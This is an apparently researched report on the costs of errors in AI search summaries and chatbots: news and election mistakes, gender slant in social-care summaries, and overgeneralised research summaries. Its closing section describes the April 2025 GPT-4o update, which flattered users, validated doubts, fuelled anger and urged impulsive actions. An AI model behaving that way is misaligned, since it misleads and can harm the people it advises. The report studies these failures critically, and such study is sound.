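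The only evidence on how often people believe the answers comes from laboratory experiments. Sap described to Ortiz an experiment in which participants saw trivia questions with only the opening words of an answer. Nearly 90% trusted the answer when the opening sounded certain, while about 90% chose to look it up themselves when the opening expressed doubt. The high case takes its 90% from this experiment, but people may be more careful with their money than with trivia. The low case is closer to the Which? survey, in which about half of the people who searched with AI trusted the results.

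*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment with summaries that stressed either the benefits or the harms of an issue. The summaries persuaded people more if they already trusted AI. The experiment measured people's attitudes and what they intended to do, but not what they then did.

Nobody has measured how often people act on wrong summaries or how much harm this does them. On the first question, Xu and colleagues suggest future research into whether users come to believe the errors and whether they seek corrections.

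The same average cost can also come from very different losses. If a million people act on wrong summaries at an average cost of $1, each of them may have lost $1, or 999,900 may have lost nothing while 100 lost $10,000 each, perhaps after bad information about a medicine or a tax deadline. In the second case the harm is concentrated, and the 100 victims would have good reason to complain if they could trace their loss to the summary.

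Multiplying averages also assumes that the factors are independent, which they probably aren't. Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died and read that there were no credible reports of his death. A newspaper headline about his death appeared just below. People will often catch an error this obvious, so the errors they believe are likely to be less obvious. Whether those do more or less harm than average is unknown.

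### What people would have read instead

The table counts every loss that follows from a wrong summary, including losses that would have happened anyway. To find the damage that summaries add, we need a baseline of what people would have read, believed or done without them. Ordinary web pages are often wrong too. Suppose 100 people ask a question and the summary misleads nine of them. If the links alone would have misled six, the summary adds three errors, and the $32.4 billion in the high case falls to $10.8 billion. If the links would have misled twelve, the summary has left people better informed, even though it misled nine. The Decoder noted that Oumi's study does not address this comparison.

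Without a summary, people might also have found no answer. When no summary appeared, the Pew panel clicked on a result in only 15% of visits. Someone who finds nothing may ask a friend or drop the matter, in which case a wrong summary would lead them to do something they otherwise would not have done. A correct summary can also prevent a mistake, and a full account of the damage would have to subtract that benefit.

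Xu and colleagues compared the sources cited in the summaries with the links on the same page, using credibility ratings from 0 to 1. The cited sources averaged 0.73 and the links 0.61, partly because half of the links led to social media and similar sites, compared with 14% of the citations. But many people look only at the top of the page, and when the researchers compared the citations with the first link alone, the link scored slightly higher, at 0.78 to 0.74. The credibility of a summary's sources was also largely unrelated to how faithfully the summary reflected them.

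The pattern also varies by subject. Czech public broadcaster ČT24's *Přehledy od AI v Googlu mohou podporovat šíření konspirací, popsala studie* describes a Queensland University of Technology test using two conspiracy theories. Google's summaries mostly rejected the older one, that aircraft trails are part of a secret weather programme. Some summaries repeated claims from the newer one, that plans for walkable "15-minute cities" are a means of surveillance. When searches were worded like a believer's, the ordinary results also included videos and posts that promoted the theories.

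The most direct comparison so far is NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), an experiment the American public broadcaster ran with NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. Each became two questions, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In July 2026 the researchers put the 30 questions to four search engines and six chatbots with web access.

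The chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time. The counts of outright failures come from *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), an article that an AI system drafted and an editor revised. The chatbots failed to challenge the story in 12 of 180 answers (7%), and the search engines failed on 18 of 120 result pages (15%). The search engines' 62 AI summaries did worse than their links but still debunked most of the stories. Google's summaries appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and were usually right, while Microsoft's Bing showed a summary for fewer than half and failed on most of those.

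So the effect of AI on this kind of error depends on the product. Someone who moves from a page of links to a chatbot would probably read fewer unchallenged falsehoods, and someone who relies on Bing's summaries would read more. But the comparison has weaknesses. NPR passed a result page if at least one relevant link did not repeat the false story uncritically, though a reader might well have clicked on another link. It also classed some chatbot answers as "muddled", about 33 of the 180 judging by the published figures. If these count as failures, the chatbots failed about a quarter of the time. In one muddled answer, Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to a French magazine that had never published it, and expressed doubt only in the sixth paragraph. Yandex, a Russian search engine, supplied a quarter of the result pages, which may have made ordinary search look worse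 than it is for most Americans.

Google objected that the questions were "rare" and that many of the failed responses still gave useful context and links. But the questions favour AI in one respect, because professional fact-checkers had already written about the stories. According to Abu-Fadel, University of Zurich political persuasion researcher Morgan Wack and his colleagues found that models rejected 93% of the false stories that a certified fact-checker had covered and 76% of the rest. Fact-checkers rarely write about flight compensation or savings limits, so chatbots may have less of an advantage on those topics.

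Results also change quickly. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that NewsGuard had found false information in 35% of chatbot answers about the news that year, though that test used different stories and a different group of chatbots.

More than half of the pages that Google's summaries cite carry advertising and earn money from visits. Xu and colleagues worry that if summaries keep taking those visits away, publishers will have less reason to produce good pages. Both the search links and the summaries built from them could then get worse, and comparing the two on the same day would not reveal the decline.

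After the test, NPR sent Microsoft the questions that Bing's summaries had failed, and Bing no longer shows summaries for them. Google said it had also updated some of its responses. The companies fixed these errors because journalists had looked for them, so no user had to notice a loss first.

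## Errors about news and voting

AI developers hear about some errors much sooner than others. If a tool misquotes a broadcaster, the broadcaster has staff who can complain to the developer to protect its reputation. A voter who gets a wrong deadline from the same tool could miss the chance to vote, but usually has nobody to complain on their behalf.

### How journalists marked the tools' news answers

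In May and June 2025, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested how well ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news in 14 languages. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran the test with the BBC and reported it in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Every broadcaster put the same 30 questions to the free version of each tool, including "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Broadcasters could also add their own questions, which brought the total to more than 3,000 answers.

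The journalists marked each answer on its accuracy, its sources and its context. They also checked whether it separated opinion from fact and whether the tool had added opinions that the broadcaster never expressed. They rated each point as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. Of the 2,709 answers to the shared questions that they marked, 45% had at least one significant issue. Sources were the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

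Gemini accounts for much of the 45%. It had a significant issue in 76% of its answers, mostly because its sources were missing or did not support what it said. The share for the other three tools combined works out to about 34%. All four tools had similar rates of significant accuracy issues, between 18% and 22%.

Some of the errors were small but could have changed what someone did. Perplexity said that Czech law prohibited surrogacy, which it does not regulate. Gemini told the BBC that buying disposable vapes would become illegal, though the ban was on selling and supplying them. Three of the tools named Francis as pope weeks after he died, including Copilot, whose answer also gave the date of his death.

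The journalists were judging how AI tools used their own organisations' work. This made the marking more precise, because a BBC journalist can quickly tell whether a quotation appears in a BBC article, but it may also have made the marking stricter. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE objected when ChatGPT said a French politician lacked "experience", because the source had suggested he lacked "preparation". Broadcasters also compete with AI tools for readers, and the EBU wants regulators to consider stepping in. Each question began by asking the tool to use the broadcaster's sources where possible, which few ordinary users would do. The 45% is probably closer to the share of answers a careful editor would have sent back than to the share that would have misled a reader.

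The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, so the EBU could compare two sets of answers that BBC journalists had marked. They found significant issues in 51% of 362 answers in the first test and 37% of 237 in the second. The fall is probably too large to be chance, and it happened even though the first test used paid versions of three of the tools. The share of answers with accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be chance in samples of this size.

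### Apple's suspended news summaries

In late 2024 Apple introduced an iPhone feature that used AI to condense several notifications from an app into a line or two. That December, a summary under the BBC's name said that Luigi Mangione, the man charged with murdering the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. He had not, and the BBC had never reported it. The BBC complained to Apple, but more errors followed, including a summary that named the winner of the world darts championship before the final was played. Apple first promised to make it clearer when AI had written a summary. In January 2025, about a month after the BBC's first complaint, it suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps.

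Nobody who read the wrong darts result lost enough to justify a claim, but the BBC had more at stake. In BBC research that the EBU cites, 42% of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its reporting contained errors. The false line appeared under the BBC's name, so the BBC could prove the error with a screenshot and knew which company to contact. When Apple suspended the feature, it also protected readers of every other news app, who had done nothing themselves.

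Chatbot errors are harder to catch and stop this way. The answers appear in private conversations, so a broadcaster may have to ask the questions itself to find out what a chatbot says about its work. Apple could switch off news summaries without making the iPhone much less useful, but a chatbot's main purpose is to answer questions. A broadcaster also has little reason to pursue an error that doesn't involve its own journalism. If a chatbot tells a Czech couple that surrogacy is illegal and cites no source, no news organisation's reputation suffers.

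### Why the election tests disagree

Questions about how to vote in the United States are easy to get wrong because the rules differ between states and even between counties. Several groups tested AI tools before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. The main error rates they reported ranged from zero to almost 40%.

The highest figure comes from Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates AI models. It tested eight models and found at least one factual error in almost 40% of answers to election questions, according to AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny*. In one answer, Claude confused a North Carolina congressman with someone else and described him as a former school superintendent.

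Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a non-profit that studies democracy, reported much lower rates. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), IFPG researchers put real voters' questions to seven AI products in October and found a clear factual error in 5.1% of answers, or 10.9% counting misleading claims. On questions about how to vote, 13.9% of answers were outdated or inaccurate. NPR also gives a rate of 5.9%, apparently for the same questions, for errors that could make someone miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step.

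The lowest error rate appears in *AI and Elections*, for which the American non-profit States United tested ChatGPT and Google's AI search. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that users in six swing states collected nearly 1,000 answers over two rounds. No factual errors were found in the second round, which covered only Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania.

| Test | AI products | What the testers counted | Share of answers |
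|---|---|---|---|
| Forum AI, reported November 2026 | 8 | At least one factual error | Almost 40% |
| Forum AI, May 2026 | 4 | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| IFPG, October 2026 | 7 | Clear factual error | 5.1% |
| IFPG, October 2026, how-to-vote questions | 7 | Outdated or inaccurate information | 13.9% |
| States United, late 2025 | 2 | Verifiable factual error | 6.9% (Google), 8.2% (ChatGPT) |
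| States United, early 2026 | 2 | Verifiable factual error | 0% |

The tests used different questions. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes the company's May test, which put 3,136 prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Its topics relevant to voters included Iran, the economy and AI as well as election procedures. A chatbot can make more errors in an answer about the economy, which involves many figures, than in one about a registration deadline, which may need only one date.

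Longer answers also tend to have a higher failure rate when a single mistake is enough to fail. Suppose that 98% of a chatbot's individual claims are correct and that its errors are independent. An answer with three claims will then contain an error about 6% of the time, and an answer with twenty claims about 33% of the time. Two testers could therefore report error rates of 6% and 33% for equally reliable chatbots. IFPG's narrower category of "clear" errors would widen the gap.

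Which chatbots were tested seems to matter less to the headline figures. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that in May nearly 36% of election answers had an error, and that Grok had the highest error rate, at nearly 52%. IFPG did not test Grok, but if the four chatbots answered equally many election questions, the other three still averaged about 31%.

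Forum AI marked the May answers with AI judges, which it adjusted until they agreed with its human experts 86% of the time. If the judges did equally well on the election answers, the true error rate could be anywhere from about 22%, if every disagreement was a false alarm, to about 50%, if every disagreement was a missed error. Forum AI also has a commercial interest in demand for outside evaluation. Anthropic, which makes Claude, responded to the May results by asking to review the underlying data.

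Anthropic raised a different objection to IFPG's test, telling NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active in the part of the research that used an application programming interface (API), which lets software send questions to a model directly. IFPG replied that it had compared the API with the web version in an internal study and got similar results. Meta had raised the same objection in 2024, when it called a test by the news site Proof News "meaningless". In *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, Proof News accepted that chatbots might answer differently from the APIs, but pointed out that other companies build their apps on the APIs, so voters may be using them without knowing it.

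The published accounts make these disputes hard to settle. Infobae, an Argentine news site, noted that AFP did not report the number of questions in Forum AI's latest test, the full list of models or the scoring method. NPR gives IFPG's percentages but does not say how many answers they are based on or who marked those answers.

Forum AI and IFPG both found more errors in Claude's answers than in ChatGPT's. In Forum AI's May test, which covered all topics, about 9% of ChatGPT's answers contained an error, compared with 41% of Claude's. IFPG found wrong or outdated information in one in ten of ChatGPT's answers about voting, one in three of Claude's, and one in four of Copilot's, which was not in the May test. If IFPG asked all seven products the same number of questions, the other four had an average error rate of about 7%. The agreement between the two groups would mean less if both had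 reached Claude through an API. Even so, for someone looking up a registration deadline, the choice of chatbot probably matters more than any of the headline averages.

### Answers that change from day to day

A chatbot can also answer a question wrongly one day and correctly the next, so a one-day test may not show what a user will get. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its staff marked the answers by hand for accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and civic responsibility, which included balance.

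Many of the answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. The recurring problems were milder. Some chatbots gave old figures as current, and several described a rule from one part of the UK as though it applied throughout the UK.

TRT Haber, a Turkish news site, gives examples from the five chatbots in the test: Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. On 15 September DeepSeek wrote that Keir Starmer was still prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave £8.86 as the weekly payment to some asylum seekers, more than a year after it had risen to £9.95. Asked how many migrants had arrived by small boat in the first half of 2026, Gemini took the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July. It did not subtract the arrivals on 1 August, so its answer of 12,210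 was slightly too high, an error few readers would have spotted.

Errors that come and go are hard to complain about. A user who checks again may get the correct answer, and a developer who tries to reproduce the fault may not find it. In 2024, CBS News reporters asked ChatGPT when postal ballots were due in North Carolina and got a wrong answer. Days later, one computer and one phone showed the correct answer, while another phone still showed the wrong one (CBS News, *ChatGPT gave incorrect answers to questions about how to vote*).

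Publishing a correction does not always correct the models' answers. In an earlier trial, Full Fact asked several models about claims it was checking, just before its article appeared and again afterwards. It recorded 39 major errors in the first five months. Some models later gave the right answer, often citing Full Fact's article, but others kept repeating the false claim.

### A postal-vote deadline a week too late

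When Forum AI asked Gemini 3.6 Flash about voting in Pennsylvania, the model gave election day, 3 November, as the last day to request a postal ballot. The deadline was a week earlier, on 27 October.

Suppose a voter in Pittsburgh believes the answer and applies on 30 October. The county rejects her application because it is late. If she is free on election day, she can vote in person and loses perhaps an hour. But if she applied because she would be working in another state that day, she probably won't vote at all.

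Unlike the air passenger who never finds out about unclaimed compensation, she knows that something has gone wrong, so d, the chance of noticing the loss in the claim model, is high. But r, the sum she could recover, is hard to establish. American law forbids buying and selling votes, so a lost vote has no market price, and she has paid nothing that Google could refund. The vote's effect is also hard to value, because one more vote would almost never have changed the result. If r is zero, the developer's expected liability is zero too. Yet plenty of people would be angry to lose their vote and would not give it up for the price of a travel insurance policy.

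Other errors about voting rules are harder to notice. In 2024 ChatGPT told CBS News that a North Carolina ballot could arrive up to three days after the election if it was postmarked by election day. The state required ballots to arrive by 7:30 p.m. on election day. A voter who posted a ballot the day before might never learn that it had arrived too late. If a chatbot gives a deadline that is too early, a voter who thinks they have missed it may not apply, and might never learn of the error either.

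A traveller who buys unnecessary insurance can in principle get the money back months later, but the Pittsburgh voter can't get her vote back once the polls have closed. Correcting Gemini's answer after the election would not help her, even at the next election, because the date will be different. A correction would have been most useful up to 27 October, while she could still apply. After that, its only use would have been to prompt her to vote in person if she could.

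The press reported both of the autumn tests on 2 November, the day before the election and six days after Pennsylvania's deadline. In NPR's example from the IFPG test, Claude gave deadlines for registering online and by post in Michigan that were later than the real ones. Michigan lets people register in person up to and including election day, so anyone who learned of the mistake in time could still have voted. Whether a wrong date stops someone from voting depends partly on how strict the state's rules are.

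Voters do have some organised allies. A campaign loses support if its voters miss a deadline, and it has the staff to contact a developer. Candidates can also object to falsehoods about themselves. In late October, AFP's fact-checkers debunked a video, probably altered with AI, that contained an unfounded accusation against a Senate candidate in Texas. NewsGuard found Google's AI Overviews, Gemini and Copilot repeating the accusation. When AFP later tested the tools, they cited fact-checkers instead. Google and Microsoft said their systems had updated as more information became available, but anyone who had voted in the meantime could not vote again.

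A campaign is less likely to hear about a wrong deadline given in a private conversation, but developers can prevent some of these errors without waiting for a complaint. In 2024 Copilot and Gemini declined to answer CBS News's questions about voting. On questions about the news, leading chatbots' refusal rate fell from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later, according to NewsGuard figures cited by the EBU. Refusing to answer protects some voters from a wrong date but withholds the correct date from the rest. A link to the state's election office would avoid that problem, though States United found that the tools did not consistently direct people to official sources.

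### How many voters the errors reach

Survey results differ on how many people ask AI tools about elections. In a survey by the National Conference on Citizenship, a non-partisan American group, two in five Americans said they had used AI to search for election information. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London think tank, cites surveys in which only a small proportion of American voters knowingly turned to chatbots for political information. Part of the difference may come from people who see AI summaries in an ordinary search engine without knowingly turning to a chatbot.

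Only 40% of respondents to a National Conference on Citizenship survey trusted AI tools to tell them when, where and how to vote, AFP reports. People who distrust an answer may check it with the election office, which is free and takes a few minutes. The tests measured how often AI tools gave wrong answers but didn't track whether voters acted on them, so they can't show how many votes were lost.

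On political issues, chatbots may leave people better informed overall. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared people who researched four political issues with a chatbot to people who used internet search. Both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, and they improved by almost exactly the same amount. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) also reports that about a third of British chatbot users had used one to look up politics or current affairs before the 2024 general election, and that 87% of those who did found the answers accurate. But someone who learns a lot about immigration or the economy from a chatbot can still get the wrong date for a postal ballot.

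## Slanted summaries of care records and research papers

The choice of facts can slant a summary even when every sentence in it is true. This is harder to check than a ballot deadline, which anyone can look up in the law. Suppose a social worker reads in a summary that an elderly woman lives alone and washes and dresses herself, but the summary leaves out her two recent falls. The woman may then get less help than she needs.

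Councils in England assess older people's needs to decide how much care to give them. A person's records can span decades, so social workers have good reason to want software that summarises them. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested whether AI models describe the same needs differently in women and men.

### How the test worked

Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics (LSE), used a paired test that changed only the person's gender. He started with the records of 3,046 older people who received care from one London council. From these he took the "pen portraits", in which social workers describe a person's needs at an assessment. He removed duplicates, portraits shorter than 200 words or longer than 500, and any that would make no sense with the gender reversed, such as one that mentioned a mastectomy.

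He then had Llama 3, a model from Meta, correct the spelling and write a second copy of each portrait with the gender changed, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith" and "she" became "he". Another program counted the sentences and words in both copies, and he discarded pairs whose counts differed. That left 617 people, with an average age of 82.

Four models summarised both copies at six lengths. Two, Llama 3 itself and Google's Gemma, were recent at the time, and the other two, BART and T5, dated from 2019. They produced 29,616 summaries, or 14,808 pairs. The university's press release, LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025), mistakenly gives the number of pairs as 29,616.

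Rickman's standard was counterfactual fairness. A model meets it if every possible output is exactly as likely for a person as it would be if only their gender were different:

P(output | record, woman) = P(output | record, man)

The models choose some of their words at random, so two summaries of the same notes rarely match word for word. Rickman therefore looked for average differences across all the pairs. He scored the emotional tone of each sentence with two existing programs, after rejecting a third that scored identical texts differently for men and women. He also counted words about health, appearance and personal judgements such as "rude", and compared how often each remaining word appeared for each gender.

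### What Gemma left out

Llama 3 showed no gender difference on any of these measures, but Gemma did. It used about 5% more words about physical health in summaries of men, and 8% more about mental health. It used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women. Of its 19 uses of "disabled", 18 described men. It more often described women as managing "despite" their difficulties.

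In one pair, Gemma wrote that an 84-year-old man living alone had a "complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". When the same notes described a woman, it wrote, "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." Both descriptions could be accurate, but a social worker who read only these summaries would probably visit the man first.

Rickman also checked whether the models had invented illnesses for one gender. He searched for 54 medical terms and found that, in almost 1.6 million chances to add a diagnosis that was not in the notes, the four models did so 18 times. So the gap in Gemma's summaries came mainly from leaving details out of the women's summaries. In one pair of summaries, the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while his female counterpart had "subsequent health complications". Someone who checked her summary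 against her notes would find it vague but not false.

Gemma's summaries were more negative in tone for men than for women. In a test of job references, researchers would probably call that a bias against men, but in social care a more negative summary may get someone more help. The two programs used to measure tone also showed little agreement on which summaries were negative, so the word counts are better evidence.

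The average difference was small. Gemma used 674 more physical-health words for men across 3,702 summaries, or about one extra word for every five or six of them. But a few omissions could be serious even if most were harmless, and these totals don't show how many women's summaries left out an important fact.

A statistical test can also miss a sentence that matters. BART, one of the older models, ended one woman's summary with the statement that she made "unwise decisions about her care needs", but left this out of the man's summary. It used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men, a difference that could be due to chance. Rickman points out that even one such sentence could influence its reader.

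### From wording to care decisions

Rickman did not measure whether the summaries changed anyone's care. He argues they could affect how quickly a social worker acts and how much help the person gets, though he expects meeting the person would correct some of the first impression. Researchers could test this by giving the two summaries to different groups of social workers and comparing the care they would offer. If both summaries carried the same name, any difference in care would come from the wording and not from the social workers' own views of men and women.

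The study has other limits. It used short notes from one part of London, and small models that Google and Meta have since replaced. Llama 3 had prepared the texts it later summarised, so its good result would be more convincing if another tool had prepared them. Rickman also cites research that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised material from Wikipedia. But he repeated the test on about 400 artificial case notes and got the same pattern for both models.

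Gender differences are common in other tests of language models. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, counted 16 studies that looked for gender bias, and all but one found it. But studies that find nothing may be less likely to be published in a journal, and many of these covered older models. The direction of the bias also varies. Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, asked models to choose between pairs of candidates for promotions, loans and university places, then swapped the gender labels and asked again. Most models chose women slightly more often. A council therefore can't infer from a hiring test whether its care summaries will be slanted, or in which direction.

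Two tests apply the same method to triage, the decision about how urgently a patient needs attention. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) swaps the gender in medical texts that include posts from Reddit. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) changes the patient's first name along with the gender, and a separate version changes only the gender, which helps show which of the two affects a model's answers. Its design also measures how much a model's answers vary when the prompt stays the same, and a gender gap has to exceed that variation to count as a slant. But these tests examine a model's recommendations, and a model could recommend the same urgency for both patients while writing a vaguer summary for one.

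### The tools councils use

More than half of English councils use language models to support social workers, according to LSE, but it is unclear which models they use. Nobody has shown that any council uses Gemma. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, counted 85 local authorities that use AI transcription in social care, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) by CARE, a Christian policy charity.

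Newcastle City Council's *Magic Notes* describes one such tool. A social worker records a conversation with a resident, software transcribes it, and an OpenAI model drafts a summary. The social worker must check the draft before copying it into the official record, where it informs assessments and care plans. The contract covers up to 6,000 hours of conversation in a year.

Summarising a conversation is safer in one respect than summarising old records, the task Rickman set. The person who checks the draft has usually just had the conversation and can notice that a fall is missing, while someone working from old records may never have met the resident. But a social worker who sees one draft at a time can't tell whether the model would have given the same fall more prominence for a man. Checks also miss cruder errors. CARE reports that false warnings of suicidal thoughts have appeared in official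 records.

Newcastle lists unfair outcomes among the tool's risks, particularly for people with strong accents or unusual speech. Its safeguards are the staff checks, templates it has tested, and a supplier-reported transcription accuracy of 98%. That figure measures whether the software transcribed the words correctly, not which of them the summary kept. The children's charity Coram (2025) also reported transcript accuracy for its pilot of Magic Notes, at over 96%, and that case notes took 50–60% less time.

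Other evaluations have also concentrated on speed. The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 39 social workers in 17 local authorities, and almost all said the tools brought meaningful benefits. But the councils' own evaluations looked at efficiency rather than the effect on people receiving care, according to Government Technology's *AI transcription in social work saving time*. A pilot in Swindon cut the time needed to write up an assessment from four hours to an hour and a half. The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) gives that figure but does not report whether anyone's care changed. It announces the first national guidance on AI in social care, which councils have no legal duty to follow.

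Nobody appears to have published a paired test of a tool that a council uses. Even if a test found a slant, that would not prove the tool had made care worse, because people leave things out too. Maxim Topaz, a nursing researcher at Columbia University, says in TechTarget's *AI scribes may miss critical SDOH data* that in a study of home healthcare, about half of the problems patients discussed never reached their records. A tool that recorded 80% of men's problems and 75% of women's would be unfair to women but could still leave them better off than the notes it replaced.

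### If 1% of assessments dropped a band

Suppose a slant moves 1% of 100,000 women's assessments down one band of support, worth two hours of home care a week at £25 an hour. These numbers are all assumptions. A thousand women would then each lose £2,600 worth of care a year, for a total of 104,000 hours, or £2.6 million. If the councils' budgets are fixed, the total amount of care would stay the same, but some of it would go to people who needed it less.

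Each of the thousand has lost far more than the complaint threshold in the earlier claim model, so they would have good reason to object if they knew. But if another 30,000 women belonged in the lower band anyway, the band would contain 31,000, and each would have a 1 in 31 chance of being there because of the slant. This is a probabilistic wrong, because even with perfect national statistics, no woman could show that she was one of the thousand.

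Her council would also struggle to see the slant. If it assessed 1,000 women and 1,000 men, chance alone would often produce a gap of two percentage points, twice the size of the slant. Across 100,000 of each, a gap of one point would stand out, but it could have other causes, because women and men who need care differ in age, health and whether they have a partner at home.

A paired test removes those differences. Suppose a tester runs both versions of 1,000 records through the software and uses a fixed rule to turn each summary into a band. With a 1% slant, about ten records would land in a lower band when the person was a woman. If none moved the other way, chance alone would produce a result that lopsided only about once in 500 tests. Real models vary from one run to the next, so a tester would need more pairs than this, but software can process thousands of records without anyone assessing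 thousands of people.

### Research summaries that claim too much

A summary can also slant a finding by leaving out its conditions. One trial found that dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 summarised it as "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients. That may be true, but a doctor reading that sentence would not learn how long the trial lasted or what the drug was compared with.

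Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, counted how often this happens. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Most were summaries of 200 abstracts, the short overviews at the top of research papers, half from medical journals and half from general science journals. They looked for three kinds of broad conclusion:

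- A statement about a whole category of people or things, such as "parental warmth is protective", in place of one about the people studied
- A result in the present tense, which suggests that it holds generally and not just in the study
- A recommendation, where the original only described a result

Two researchers classified the texts, and a third, who did not know which texts came from a model, checked 100 of them and mostly agreed. The researchers counted an overgeneralisation whenever a summary contained a broad conclusion and the original did not. They did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader claim, so some of these summaries may have been right.

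Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion. The table shows how many of the summaries contained one after a simple request and after a prompt that told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
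| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

The warning made summaries less faithful for every model in the table except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee could only speculate about why. A careful user who added such a warning might well get a less faithful summary and trust it more.

Most of the changes made conclusions broader. After the simple request, ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 of the 80 cautious abstracts and narrowed only 3 of the 20 broad ones. If the errors were random, we would expect the two rates to be closer. One possible cause is approval training, which can favour firm answers over hedged ones. Models may also have learned the pattern from scientists' own writing, since 88 of the 100 abstracts in the general science journals already contained a broad conclusion.

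To compare the models with people, Peters and Chin-Yee used 100 full medical articles that experts had already summarised for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The summaries from GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek were significantly broader than the articles, while the experts' summaries were not. The odds of a summary being broader than its article were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the experts (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

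The paper describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which overstates the difference because 4.85 is a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. If 40 of 100 expert summaries contain a broad conclusion, the odds are 40 to 60. Multiplying those odds by 4.85 gives about 76 in 100 for the models, which is less than twice as many. The difference is still large, but the experts were writing for other doctors, and a university press office might have exaggerated as much as the models did.

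The newest models in the study date from early 2025, and their developers have since released several newer generations. Among those tested, newer models tended to generalise more than older ones, though ChatGPT-4.5 did so less than ChatGPT-4o, and the Claude models' summaries stayed close to the original texts. The experiment needs repeating before anyone applies its percentages to current products. It did not examine whether doctors or patients acted differently after reading a broader summary.

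### Who can detect a slant

A doctor who doubts a research summary can open the paper and see that the summary presents a 26-week result as a general one. A single change like this looks like ordinary simplification, and the bias becomes clear only when someone counts such changes across many summaries. A woman whose care summary played down her needs could obtain her file and compare the summary with the full notes, but she couldn't see the summary that a man with the same notes would have received.

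Developers who wait for users to object will have the same difficulty. HealthDay's *Trump And Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards For AI Healthcare Tools* (2026) reports that Abridge, an American maker of medical note-taking software, compares each version with earlier ones and then monitors clinicians' edits, ratings and comments. Clinicians have a reason to correct a wrong note, but much less reason to change an accurate one that is slightly too positive. Comparing versions won't reveal a slant that the earlier ones shared.

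Someone who investigates later needs the original recording or transcript, but Topaz says most medical note-taking systems delete both soon after producing the note. Newcastle's supplier keeps them for up to 120 days. After that, the council has the approved notes but cannot find out what the drafts left out.

Tennison, who chairs a panel that advises the British government, writes in *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* (2026) that public bodies also find it hard to test language models, especially when they lack examples of good, correct answers. A paired test avoids this problem because the tester only needs to know whether the two versions differ, not what a perfect summary would contain. For the same reason, a tool that understated everybody's needs equally would pass.

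Rickman ran his test on a consumer graphics card and published the code and the artificial case notes. A council could therefore run a first test of its own tool without exposing anybody's records, though if the tool works from recordings, the council would need its supplier's help to feed in text.

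## Agreeable and overconfident advice

A user can read a chatbot's bad advice in full and not complain, because they like the part that is wrong. Suppose a man describes a quarrel with his sister, and the chatbot wrongly tells him that he has nothing to apologise for. He is pleased, gives the answer a thumbs-up and doesn't call her. A passenger who drops a compensation claim because of bad advice sends the developer no feedback about the error, but this man sends feedback that counts in favour of the wrong answer.

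### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, hoping to improve its personality. Users complained that the model had become fawning, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI article. A post on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, quoted the line "You are divine and chosen". In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

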